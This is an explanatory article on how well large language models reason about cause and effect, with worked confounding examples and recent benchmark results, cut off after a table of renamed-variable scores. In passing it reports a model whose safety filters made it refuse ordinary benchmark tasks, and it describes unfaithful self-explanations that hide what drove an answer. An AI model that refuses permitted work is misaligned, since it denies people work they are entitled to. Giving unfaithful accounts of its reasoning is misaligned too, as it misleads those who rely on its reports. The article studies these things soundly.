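# How reliably large language models reason about cause and effect, and what causal attribution methods explain

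## The basic ideas of causal reasoning and causal attribution

Causal reasoning means working out what causes what, what an action would change, or what would have happened if something had been different. A doctor does it when judging whether a drug cured a patient, and a town council does it when considering whether a new speed limit would prevent accidents. People now ask large language models such questions. These models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they learn from large amounts of text how to continue a text piece by piece.

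Causal questions also arise about the model itself, such as whether a sentence in the prompt or a component inside the model led to its answer. Researchers use causal attribution methods to try to answer these questions. They change or remove part of the prompt or part of the model's internal state, and attribute the resulting change in the output to that part.

Whether a model reasons well about causes in the world is a separate question from whether anyone can say what caused the model's own output. *Causal Inference with Large Language Model* (Ma, 2024), a survey, makes a similar division of the literature into "LLMs for causality" and "causality for LLMs". A good result on one question is not by itself evidence about the other. A model may answer a question about a drug correctly because it memorized an encyclopedia article, without anyone being able to show that this is what happened.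 An attribution method may correctly trace a foolish answer to the sentence that the model misread.

### A small causal model

*The DAG behind the data* (Freiberger, 2026) uses ice cream sales and drownings to show how correlation can mislead. Both rise in summer because hot weather leads more people to buy ice cream and to swim. Heat is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables rise and fall together even if neither affects the other. A causal graph represents this with arrows from each cause to its effects: sales ← heat → drowning. The missing arrow between sales and drowning matters as much as the other two, because leaving it out means assuming that neither directly affects the other.

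A structural causal model goes further than the graph and supplies a rule for every variable. In the definition of Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, each rule computes a variable from its direct causes and from background factors outside the model, which play the part of noise. Take a seaside town, with invented numbers:

- Half of all days are hot.
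- Ice cream sales are high on 80% of hot days and 20% of cool days.
- Someone drowns on 10% of hot days and 2% of cool days, whatever the sales.

One can picture the noise in the last rule as a random number between 0 and 1 that comes up afresh each day. Someone drowns if the number is below 0.10 on a hot day, or below 0.02 on a cool one. Over 1,000 days the rules produce, on average, these counts:

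| | High-sales days | Of these, days with a drowning | Low-sales days | Of these, days with a drowning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hot days | 400 | 40 | 100 | 10 |
| 500 cool days | 100 | 2 | 400 | 8 |
| All 1,000 days | 500 | 42 (8.4%) | 500 | 18 (3.6%) |

In the bottom row alone, drownings are more than twice as common when sales are high. In symbols, P(drowning | high sales) = 0.084 and P(drowning | low sales) = 0.036, where the vertical bar means "among the days on which we observe".

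Now suppose the council subsidises ice cream so heavily that sales are high every day, hot or cool. This is an intervention, written do(sales = high). To compute its effect, we delete the old rule for sales, set sales to "high", and leave every other rule alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes this as "breaking" the arrows that point into the variable, since the weather no longer affects sales. Drownings still occur on 50 of the 500 hot days and 10 of the 500 cool days, so P(drowning | do(sales = high)) = 0.06. A ban on ice cream, do(sales = low), also gives 0.06, so changing sales has no effect on the probability of a drowning in this example.

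The gap between 8.4% and 6% comes entirely from how one weights the two kinds of day. Among days that merely happen to have high sales, 80% are hot, so the observed rate is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.084. The subsidy does not change the weather, so under the intervention the weights stay at one half each: 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.06. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives the general formula for a single confounder Z:

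P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z), summed over the values z of Z.

Everything on the right-hand side is observable, so the council could predict what a subsidy would do without paying for one. However, it would need weather records and the right graph. If school holidays also raised both sales and swimming, correcting for heat alone would leave some of the false link in place. Pearl points out that when X may also affect Y directly, the data cannot be used to detect a mistake in such a three-variable graph, so the estimate's validity depends entirely on the graph's assumptions. Identifiability is the technical term for whether the available evidence is enough to determine a single answer to a causal question.

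A randomised trial avoids the difficulty by carrying out the intervention. Researchers assign the drug by coin flip, so wealth, age and severity of illness no longer affect who takes it.

Confounding can also reverse the sign of an effect. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a population in which 74% of the patients who take a certain drug survive, against 32% of those who do not. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. This happens because doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure, who in this population are all naturally resistant to the disease. These patients do well on the drug, but it kills the others.

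### The causal ladder

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, often pictured as the rungs of a ladder. For the seaside town they might be:

- Association, or seeing: how often does someone drown on days when ice cream sales are high? (8.4%)
- Intervention, or doing: how often would someone drown if the council made sales high every day? (6%)
- Counterfactual, or imagining: someone drowned on a particular hot day. Would there have been a drowning that day if it had been cool? (20%, by a calculation that follows below)

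An answer on the bottom rung does not determine the answer on the rung above, because different mechanisms can produce the same records. An imaginary second town could have the same records of sales and drownings as the original, even though its weather has nothing to do with drowning. In this town, ice cream gives swimmers cramp, so someone drowns on 8.4% of high-sales days and 3.6% of low-sales days. Unlike in the original town, a subsidy would raise the drowning rate to 8.4%. More data of the same kind would not help, and Pearl makes the same point about passive observation in general, however large the data set.

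Computing the counterfactual takes three steps, usually called abduction, action and prediction (*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, 2026). Abduction infers the noise from what happened. Someone drowned on a hot day, so that day's random number must have been below 0.10. Action sets the weather to cool. Prediction then runs the drowning rule again with the same random number. On a cool day, someone drowns if the number is below 0.02. A number between 0 and 0.10 falls below 0.02 one time in five, so the counterfactual probability of drowning is 20%. An intervention that made all days cool would give a rate of only 2%. The counterfactual figure is higher because we already know that this day's random number was low.

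Whether 20% is right depends on a detail that no experiment could check. Suppose that each day had two unrelated random numbers, one that counts if the day is hot and another that counts if it is cool, perhaps because different people swim in different weather. A drowning on a hot day would then carry no information about what would have happened had the day been cool, and the answer would be 2%. Both versions of the town produce the same records and respond identically to every intervention on heat, sales or drowning. Bareinboim and colleagues give a starker example, with two models of a patient who took a treatment and died. Without the treatment, she would certainly have died in one model and certainly have lived in the other, but a perfect randomised trial would give the same result in both.

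They also prove the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which holds that, for almost all structural causal models, knowledge confined to one level cannot answer some questions at a higher level. "Almost all" means that a model drawn at random from a smooth distribution would have zero probability of being an exception. An analyst can still make causal inferences by adding assumptions, as the council did with its graph. But a counterfactual question may have no single right answer until someone supplies the rules of the model or some substitute for them, and anyone who sets such questions as a test has to take this into account. As Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, the ladder applies equally to claims about the inner workings of a language model.

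### Causal discovery

The seaside example started from a known graph. Causal discovery means inferring the graph from data, background knowledge or both. Algorithms that use data alone typically check which variables are correlated and which correlations disappear when another variable is held fixed. In the town's records, sales and drownings are correlated overall, but the drowning rate is 10% on hot days and 2% on cool days, whether sales are high or low. On the usual assumptions, this rules out a direct arrow between sales and drowning, but it doesn't determine the direction of the other arrows. Three graphs fit the pattern equally well: heat causes both, sales cause heat and heat causes drowning, or drowning causes heat and heat causes sales. We reject the last two because we know from outside the table that neither ice cream sales nor drownings warm the weather.

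Some patterns do fix the direction of causation. If two uncorrelated variables become correlated once a third is held fixed, and there are no hidden common causes, then both cause the third. Knowing the order of events in time can also determine the graph if there are no hidden common causes. So can certain assumptions about the form of the equations and the noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes several such results. Hidden common causes make the graph harder to determine, because they allow more graphs to fit the same data.

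Language models bring new information to the task because, as Ma notes, they can use the variable names and the problem description as well as the numbers. This helps because the data don't contain background knowledge, but it also makes a correct answer harder to interpret. A model given columns headed "temperature" and "ice cream sales" can correctly conclude that temperature affects sales without using the data in those columns.

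### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It takes in all the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program running the model picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

Two sources shape the probabilities. One is the context, which is the text and data in the prompt, such as a news article or a table of drownings. The other is memorised knowledge, which researchers also call parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the many numerical settings adjusted during training. Answering a question does not ordinarily change the parameters. A model can use facts from its training that appear nowhere in the prompt, and its answer does not show which source each part came from.

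A model asked whether banning ice cream would prevent drownings has very likely seen the example in training and can answer "no" without any data. If the town's table is in the prompt, the model may again answer "no", but it may have either compared the rates within hot and cool days or recognised a textbook example. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) takes causal reasoning in these systems to mean discerning cause and effect from a text, and raises the question of whether the ability is genuine or a "mirage", which a right answer to a familiar question cannot settle.

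The same prompt can produce different answers because the program picks tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities. If a model gives "no" a probability of 0.9 and "yes" a probability of 0.1, it will answer "yes" about one time in ten. Longer answers vary more because each token becomes part of the input for the next, so an early difference can change the rest of the argument. A particular sequence of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, appears only about 35% of the time.

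Random sampling complicates attribution because an answer that changes after an experimenter deletes a sentence from the prompt may have changed by chance. To account for this, the experimenter can run each version of the prompt many times, or compare the probability of the original answer before and after the deletion. Always choosing the most probable token makes the output steadier, but it hides how close the second most probable token was.

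### Sources that cause an answer and sources that support it

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) names two meanings of "attribution" in this literature. Corroborative attribution finds sources that support a statement, as a footnote does. Those sources would support the statement even if a different model had produced it. Contributive attribution finds the sources that made a particular model produce the statement.

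Worledge and colleagues define contributive attribution for training data by asking how the output would differ if the model had trained without a given source. In their example, a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. On one of their measures, a training document contributed to this answer if, without it, the model would have said only "at least 3,000 kilometres". It did not contribute if the model would have said "3,475,000 metres", because that is the same claim in other units. Older measures are based instead on how much the model's loss, a numerical penalty for poor predictions, would change, and the loss can change even when the meaning of the output does not.

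The same idea applies to the prompt, where it takes much less computation, because we can delete a sentence and run the model again without training a new one. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses contributive attribution in this sense and describes a case where the two meanings differ. A model misreads a fact in the context and states something false. A search for corroboration may find nothing, because nothing in the context supports the statement, whereas contributive attribution would identify the fact that the model misread. In the seaside town, the prompt might contain the true sentence "drownings are more common on days with high ice cream sales". That sentence might cause the model to conclude that a ban would save lives, even though it doesn't support that conclusion.

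The opposite can also happen. A model might answer from memory that heat explains both trends, while a document in the prompt happens to contain the same claim. The document is a good citation, but if deleting it doesn't change the answer, there is no sign that it contributed. Readers need corroboration to check a claim and contributive attribution to learn why the model made it.

### Faithful explanations

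Models also explain themselves in words, and these explanations can be persuasive without being true of the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can be either one without the other. In one of the paper's examples, a separate component of a system learns to write explanations from ones written by people. Its explanations may read well, but nothing guarantees that they are connected to how the system made its decision. This is dangerous in another of the paper's examples, where a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that is plausible but not faithful.

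For causal attribution, the useful version of the definition is that a faithful explanation names what actually influenced the output. This makes faithfulness independent of whether the reasoning is any good. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a warning from the researcher Camburu against confusing a faithful explanation with a correct argument for the task. Suppose a model recommends the ice cream ban "because sales and drownings rise together". If that correlation did drive the recommendation, the explanation is faithful, and the reasoning is bad. Suppose instead that a model rejects the ban and talks sensibly about hot weather, when what tipped it was a remark in the prompt that the teacher expects a "no". Everything it says about the world is then true, and the explanation is unfaithful. (Causal discovery has a "faithfulness condition" of its own, an assumption about which statistical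 independences a graph should account for. It is unrelated.)

Faithfulness is harder to check than to define because researchers cannot directly compare a model's explanation with its decision process. They rely on indirect tests, such as changing something in the prompt and seeing whether the effect on the answer matches what the explanation implies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Their results can vary across tasks and models, and the thesis still considers validating faithfulness an open problem.

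## How language models score on causal questions with known answers

Answers to causal questions are hard to mark because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, and people disagree about the causes of most real events. Researchers who build benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, therefore tend to ask about invented worlds, where they know the right answers because they set the rules. They write the rules as a structural causal model, use a computer to generate data from it, and show a language model the data, a story about the data, or both.

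A score of 60% is poor on yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%, but impressive on a task where guessing almost never works. A score's age also matters, because the leading models change every few months and many of the results below are for models that their makers have since replaced.

### Early results

Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one causes the other. It chose correctly 97% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and beat statistical algorithms that use the variables' measured values. Because GPT-4 needed only the names, the result left open whether it had reasoned out the answers or recalled the pairs from its training data.

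Jin, Chen and colleagues (2023) built CLadder, a benchmark that depends less on familiar names. Each of its 10,000 yes-or-no questions describes a causal graph and the relevant probabilities in words, so the answer follows from formal rules. GPT-4 got 62% right, or 70% when the prompt led it through the steps of a causal analysis. Each question in Corr2Cause, another 2023 benchmark, lists which variables are correlated and which are independent, and the model has to judge whether a causal claim follows. The 17 models that Jin, Liu and colleagues tested did little better than chance.

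*A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (2024) argued that some tests of this period measured language understanding rather than causal reasoning. It recommended open-ended questions about interventions or counterfactuals that a model could not answer from memory. Most later benchmarks follow at least part of that advice.

### Models and people on two causes of one effect

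Psychologists have long studied how people reason about two causes that share an effect. Suppose an alarm rings if and only if there is a burglary or an earthquake, and each happens independently on one night in ten. The alarm then rings on 19% of nights. If it rings, the probability of a burglary rises from 10% to 0.10 / 0.19, or about 53%. If we then learn that there was an earthquake, the probability falls back to 10%, because the earthquake already accounts for the alarm. This drop is called explaining away. If we don't know whether the alarm rang, learning of an earthquake shouldn't change our estimate of the probability of a burglary.

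Dettki, Lake and colleagues gave problems with this structure to people and to four models from 2023 and 2024 (*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us? Even Better?*, 2025). The models ranged from judging much as people do to following the rules of probability more closely. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus came nearest to the correct pattern and explained away, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did not. People and all four models wrongly treated the two causes as related when nothing was known about the effect, though Claude did so least. Both people and models were good at predicting the effect from its causes.

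These problems have three variables and need no data analysis, so doing well on them is a modest achievement. But the results show that a model's answers can differ from human judgements because the model is more accurate.

### A Simpson's paradox question, worked through

Statistical questions are harder because the model has to notice what kind of problem it has. Du, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, wrote 75 questions on 15 classic difficulties in causal inference and called the set CausalPitfalls. One of the 15 is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the whole population reverses inside every subgroup. Their illustration involves a treatment, recovery and age. Here is a version with invented numbers:

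| | Treated | Of these, recovered | Untreated | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 400 | 320 (80%) | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Older patients | 100 | 30 (30%) | 400 | 160 (40%) |
| All patients | 500 | 350 (70%) | 500 | 250 (50%) |

In both age groups, the recovery rate was 10 percentage points lower for treated patients than for untreated patients. The bottom row shows a higher overall rate for treated patients, 70% against 50%, only because most of them were younger, and younger patients usually recover with or without treatment. Someone who looked only at that row could wrongly conclude that the treatment helps.

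Age is a confounder because it affects both who takes the treatment and who recovers, so the adjustment formula from the seaside town applies. Half of the 1,000 patients are young and half are old. If everyone took the treatment, the recovery rate would be 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 55%. If nobody took it, the rate would be 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 65%. The treatment therefore lowers the recovery rate by 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 16 points, and a doctor should not recommend it.

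The arithmetic is easy, but whether to do it depends on information that isn't in the table. Suppose the two rows were "low blood pressure after a month" and "high blood pressure after a month", and a coin flip decided who got the treatment. The rows would then record something the treatment changed. With the same numbers, the bottom row would give the right answer, and the treatment would raise recovery by 20 points, mainly by lowering blood pressure.

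Du and colleagues asked each question in five versions with fewer and fewer hints. The easiest version of the Simpson's question names the confounder and tells the model to adjust for it, while the hardest only asks whether the treatment affects the outcome. OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025, was the best of the ten models. Across all 15 topics, it earned 61% of the marks on the easiest versions and 18% on the hardest when it answered directly from the data. When it could write and run code first, it earned 57% and 33%. Its overall averages were 40.7% without code and 43.0% with it. Answers were graded on a rubric, so there is no guessing rate to compare these scores with.

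The fall from 61% to 18% suggests that the model could often adjust for a confounder when told to, but failed to identify the need on its own. Some of the fall may come from the marking, if the rubric rewards details that are requested only in the easier versions. GPT-4o marked the answers, and on a sample of 150 its marks differed from those of three human statisticians by an average of 11% of the maximum mark.

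Models also drew causal conclusions that the data didn't support. Du and colleagues gave several models real data on research funding in the Netherlands, in which women had a lower overall success rate than men. Every model attributed the gap to either gender bias or Simpson's paradox. A careful analysis supports neither explanation, because the differences within each discipline are small enough to be due to chance and women did not apply disproportionately to the most competitive fields.

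In another demonstration, the data showed that a drink was either good or bad for health, and the drink was called either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered according to the brand name in all four combinations, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial every time. Each model was therefore right in two of the four cases, the score expected from random guessing. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the result is not evidence about their successors.

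### Recognising the structure

A low score on a causal question doesn't show which step of the reasoning went wrong. In *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split counterfactual reasoning into four steps and tested each separately, supplying the correct results of the earlier steps so that an early mistake could not affect a later score.

In one example, a student from a low-income family had no tutoring, studied five hours a week and scored 78 in an exam. The question is what the student would have scored with tutoring. The model must first identify each variable's role. Tutoring is the exposure, the variable whose effect is in question. Family income is a background factor, the exam score is the outcome, and study time is a mediator, a variable through which tutoring affects the score. The model then draws the causal arrows between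 them, identifies what the question changes, and works out the new study time and score.

Most models drew the arrows well, scoring above 90 out of 100 on F1, a measure that falls both when a model misses correct items and when it adds wrong ones. Yang and colleagues point out that this step follows almost by rule once someone has labelled the variables. Models also easily spotted what the question changes on most of the datasets. They had more trouble labelling the variables, especially mediators, which a text often leaves unstated. GPT-5 scored 92 for the exposure and 87 for the mediator on everyday what-if questions, but 72 and 66 on questions about generating computer code.

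Newer models have little trouble identifying causal structure when a story spells it out. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and all of them recovered the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. *CausalityCheck* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models and found that, on complex tasks, they still misidentified causal chains and relied on "empirical inference" where the question called for causal reasoning.

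*ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) tests whether language models can work out causal structure from data, using 1,300 puzzles about hidden systems of on/off variables. Each puzzle contains several small tables, and in each table an experimenter has forced some variables to particular values. The model has to write a rule for every variable that isn't given, such as "Y = not R", and a program then runs those rules under interventions the model has not seen. In the 250 puzzles that conceal the order in which variables affect each other, GPT-5.4 was the best language model as of May 2026. Its F1 score for identifying which variables directly affect which was 0.89 out of 1, but it got the whole set of connections right in only 28% of puzzles. Even one wrong connection can lead to a wrong prediction about an intervention.

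### Deciding what the data can answer

The analyst in the Simpson's example had to choose between the pooled and the adjusted comparison. Sometimes neither is right, because the data and the graph are not enough to determine the effect. CausalDS, by Leban and colleagues, includes such cases, so the correct response to some of its questions is to say that there is no answer. A program generates a causal model, a story describing it and a table of data, then produces questions from all three levels of the causal ladder. The language model can write and run code to answer them.

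One story is about farmers who receive a subsidy for irrigation. The subsidy influences whether a farmer irrigates, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Statisticians call the subsidy an instrument because it works a little like a coin flip that encourages some farmers to irrigate. But the unmeasured permeability of the soil affects both the decision to irrigate and the erosion.

Given some further assumptions, an instrument can reveal the effect on farmers whose decision the subsidy changes, but it can't by itself reveal the average effect over all farmers, since irrigation may do more damage on one kind of soil than another. A precise average therefore requires an assumption that the graph doesn't contain. In the most common reasoning error that Leban and colleagues found, models treated the graph as enough to determine an effect when it was not, usually because of an instrument.

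There were two exams, each run three times. The 100-task exam imitates the mix of problems in real datasets, and the 200-task exam focuses on difficult ones. The table shows, for a selection of the models, the average percentage of right-or-wrong items passed and the percentage passed in all three runs.

| Model (2026 results) | 100-task exam, average | 100-task exam, all three runs | 200-task exam, average | 200-task exam, all three runs |
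|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1 | 94.1 | 90.4 | 86.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6 | 61.8 | 85.4 | 81.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5 | 64.7 | 83.9 | 81.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 70.6 | 69.0 | 63.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7 | 67.6 | 64.5 | 57.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2 | 41.2 | 47.4 | 32.0 |

The model should answer some of these questions and abstain on others, so no single guessing rate applies. Claude Fable 5.1 did worse on the supposedly easier exam partly because its safety filters made it refuse some tasks. Leban and colleagues removed scenarios that triggered such refusals before they created the harder exam.

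GPT-5.5 scored 69% on the harder exam and GPT-6 Astra scored 90%, so a claim about "language models" can quickly go out of date. Many models were still poor at abstaining. Leban and colleagues report that models which answered nearly every answerable question correctly abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. This is a serious fault in an analyst, because a client who receives a confident number cannot tell that it has no basis.

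### Calculating

Models can use code to do much of the arithmetic if they are able to write it. In CausalPitfalls, running code raised o4-mini's score on confounding from 41% to 62%. But it lowered the overall average of Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, from 14% to 8%, because many of its programs crashed.

The models in ReplaySCM had no tools, so they had to find rules that fit all the tables by reasoning alone. On 29% of the puzzles with a concealed order, GPT-5.4 produced rules that fit all the tables it could see and all the new interventions. Guessing would almost never succeed. A conventional search program scored 62% on the same puzzles, so much of the difficulty lies in the search, which a model that can run code could hand over to such a program.

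The search program found rules that fit all the visible tables in more than 99% of puzzles, but over a third of its solutions failed on the new interventions. Several sets of rules can fit the same tables, so a perfect score was probably impossible. Batzoglou added tables in later versions to reduce this ambiguity, but models still did worse when the order was hidden than when they were told it.

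Estimating an effect from noisy data also requires stating how uncertain the estimate is. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but in CausalDS the models' intervals did so less often on both exams. In three quarters of the misses, the estimate was good but the interval was too narrow. Stating uncertainty was every model's weakest skill. On the harder exam, GPT-6 Astra got the most right-or-wrong items correct but came fourth on the combined score because of its intervals. GLM 5.3, an open model from China, came first.

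### Working out what would have happened

In the last step of their study, Yang and colleagues gave the models the correct graph and the hypothetical change, and asked them to predict the outcome. GPT-5 scored 88 on everyday what-if questions and 69 on code generation, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75 and 47. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models are not good enough at following an effect along a chain of causes.

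That conclusion is safest when the question includes the rules. In the tutoring example, the expected answer is that the student would have studied for nine hours and scored 85, but the story doesn't specify how much tutoring increases studying. A model that answers eight hours and 84 has guessed differently, not necessarily reasoned worse. The counterfactual about the seaside town also lacked the rules needed to settle on one answer. Arithmetic in an unfamiliar number base does have fixed rules, and on that task GPT-5 scored 83 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.

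*CoBe*, by Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues, avoids the problem by accepting any answer consistent with the causes in the story. Its benchmark contains 2,377 short scenarios, each with a request to rewrite the text as if one thing had been different. A rewrite is correct if it updates everything the change would affect and nothing else. In one scenario, a surgeon sees a fracture on a scan and schedules an operation, and the model is asked to rewrite the story as if he had recommended physiotherapy.

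Claude Opus 4.7 removed the fracture in its rewrite, which made physiotherapy a sensible choice. But the request was for an intervention, which changes the surgeon's decision and leaves the patient's leg as it was. The expected rewrite therefore keeps the fracture and has the hospital staff react with alarm. If we had only learned that a surgeon had recommended physiotherapy, we would guess that nothing was broken.

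Gemini 3.1 Pro made a similar mistake in a story about an astronomer who has noticed that the sky stays clear whenever he plays classical music on the drive to his observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a comet. When asked to rewrite the story with the music on, Gemini also changed the weather to a clear sky.

In 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro got 55.7% of the scenarios right, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 53.7%, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 52.4%. The answers are open-ended, so random text would score well below 50%. Still, Gemma 27B, a much smaller model, got 48.5%, only 4 to 7 points less than the other three. The most common error was to change events that the intervention could not have affected.

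The models may have understood causation but misread the request. Someone who asks for a rewritten story may want a coherent one, and a surgeon who ignores a broken leg would seem odd. Raghavan and colleagues tried three phrasings and found almost no difference between them. This only partly rules out a misreading, because all three ask the model to rewrite the passage and none says outright that earlier events must stay fixed. Another concern is that Claude Opus 4.7 graded every model's answers, including its own, although human experts largely agreed with its verdicts.

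### Designing experiments

Unlike the tests above, *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has models collect their own data. The model designs a drone by deciding how strongly to protect each of seven components, such as the engine and the antenna. It can try out designs on 200 drones in up to ten flights before submitting a final one. 1,000 drones then fly with the final design, and the score is the percentage that survive.

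The available records are misleading because they cover only the drones that came back. In one family of scenarios, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone. Bad weather destroys some antennas, and drones without a working one are more likely to escape, so most of the survivors have damaged antennas. Strengthening the antenna makes matters worse, although it is the natural response to these records.

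Of the 30 models in the July 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 68.0% of its drones surviving. GPT-5.5 reached 66.8%, and giving it the largest reasoning budget did not help (65.4%). Survival was 52.0% with a random design and between 78% and 85% with the best possible designs, depending on the scenario. When Chen and colleagues removed the bias from the records, average survival rose from 63.8% to 72.5%, so the bias accounts for a good part of the shortfall.

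Some of the remaining gap has causes other than bad reasoning. A player who splits 200 drones evenly over ten flights has 20 per flight, and if the true survival rate is 70%, the result of one flight will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. Chen and colleagues worked out the best designs from the game's rules, which players can't see, so even a perfect reasoner with 200 drones might fall short of those designs. Noise may also help explain why some models found the right antenna setting and then abandoned it, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in one session after a flight with 70% survival.

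The written explanations are better evidence that the tested models lacked understanding. Only 5–7% of sessions earned credit for causal reasoning in the report that accompanied the final design, and even designs that survived well often came with explanations that missed the mechanism. The three language models that graded the reports agreed only moderately on causal reasoning, but the final test results give some independent support for the grades. Among sessions with high survival in the trial flights, those whose reports identified the causal mechanism did slightly better in the final test than in the trials, and the others did worse.

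Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Bench*, looked more closely at how models experiment. The model must find which variables directly affect an outcome, and by how much. The variables have random strings for names, so background knowledge can't help. The model has a budget for observing the system and intervening in it, and interventions use more of the budget than observations.

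Suppose A affects the outcome only through B. Changing A will change the outcome, so A can look like a direct cause. To rule this out, a model must change A while holding B fixed. Liu and colleagues call this a controlled experiment, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely ran one. When they gave it the results of controlled experiments, it identified the direct causes exactly in 14 of 15 systems. When they gave it results from experiments in which the other variables could vary, it did so in only 9, because it mistook a variable's total effect for its direct effect. A budget 125 times as large raised its success rate when working alone from 17% to 78%, but it used the increase to test more variables and still rarely held the others fixed.

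Liu and colleagues attribute 94.4% of the errors in their main setting to designing experiments rather than drawing conclusions from them. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounts for 2,876 of the errors, while no other model in their breakdown has more than 134, so the percentage largely describes one model.

The counting method also ignores observational evidence. The models had often collected enough observational data to find the direct causes by ordinary regression alone, but had not run the regression. When Liu and colleagues counted this data as evidence, the share of errors due to missing evidence fell from 94% to 31%. In most of the errors, the model then had the evidence but drew no conclusion from it. A short script that ran the regression found the exact set of direct causes in 296 of 300 trials, using a fifth of the standard budget.

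Instructions helped to some extent. After Liu and colleagues added a five-step procedure to the prompt, three models that had never run a controlled experiment began to do so, and they identified all the direct causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of cases. In the same comparison, GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to and identified all the direct causes in every case. On a harder version with nonlinear effects, it also estimated the shape of those effects most accurately of the eleven models compared.

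## Changing the prompt to separate context from memorised knowledge

Causal Discovery Bench named its variables with random strings, so models could not use memorised knowledge about them. But most causal questions are about familiar things, such as smoking or rainfall, and a correct answer may depend more on training than on the prompt. Researchers can measure this dependence with counterfactual prompting. They change one element of a question, such as the variable names, ask it again and compare the answers. If accuracy falls, the model was probably relying on something that the change removed.

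It is harder to say what the fall implies about reasoning, because almost any edit changes several things at once.

### The causal parrots hypothesis

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models cannot be causal and only "talk causality". It explains their successes with a meta structural causal model, whose variables encode causal facts about other structural causal models. In the seaside town, the ordinary variables are heat, ice cream sales and drownings. A variable in the meta model might be the fact that heat leads to drownings. People write about such facts, so words like "heat" and "drowning" appear together in sentences that state the causal link. A program that only learns which words go together will also learn the link.

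This would explain how a model can answer questions about interventions without having intervened in anything. It is trained on text it passively observes, but that text includes other people's reports of experiments. If the hypothesis is right, models recite causal knowledge, and Zečević and colleagues found that the models of the time were weak even at that. *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* surveyed 39 tasks and concluded that a significant proportion tested recitation rather than reasoning.

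The parroting hypothesis predicts that accuracy will fall when the prompt lacks familiar content, and that a model will tend to give the memorised answer even when the prompt calls for a different one. Correct answers that no training text could have contained would count against the hypothesis, but models can learn methods from training text as well as facts. For example, a model that has read statistics textbooks can apply the adjustment formula to new numbers. If applying a learned method counts as parroting, the hypothesis also describes most statistics students. Changes to the prompt can test the narrower hypothesis that models only recall facts.

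Some versions of the view cannot be tested this way. No test score could refute the position in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025), which holds that models learn causal relations as linguistic associations, and that these are often enough to mimic human causal reasoning. The paper adds that if future models included a component for inferring explanations, this would only reinforce the point, because it would show that current models needed one.

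### Renaming the variables

The simplest design replaces meaningful names with symbols or invented words. "Does smoking increase the chance of cancer?" becomes "Does X1 increase the chance of X2?", and the probabilities in the question stay the same. A model that works only from the probabilities should give the same answer to both.

In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) did this to CLadder, the 2023 benchmark of yes-or-no questions, and to CRASS and e-CARE, two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday causes. They tested five small models and nine larger ones with openly available weights. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The small-model averages for CRASS and e-CARE leave out one model that gave the same answer to every question.

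| | Small models, original | Small models, renamed | Larger models, original | Larger models, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, intervention questions (guessing: 50) | 61.8 | 54.2 | 64.2 | 57.5 |
| CRASS (guessing: 25) | 74.8 | 47.8 | 91.6 | 62.0 |
| e-CARE (guessing: 50) | 68.3 | 57.2 | 81.1 | 63.0 |

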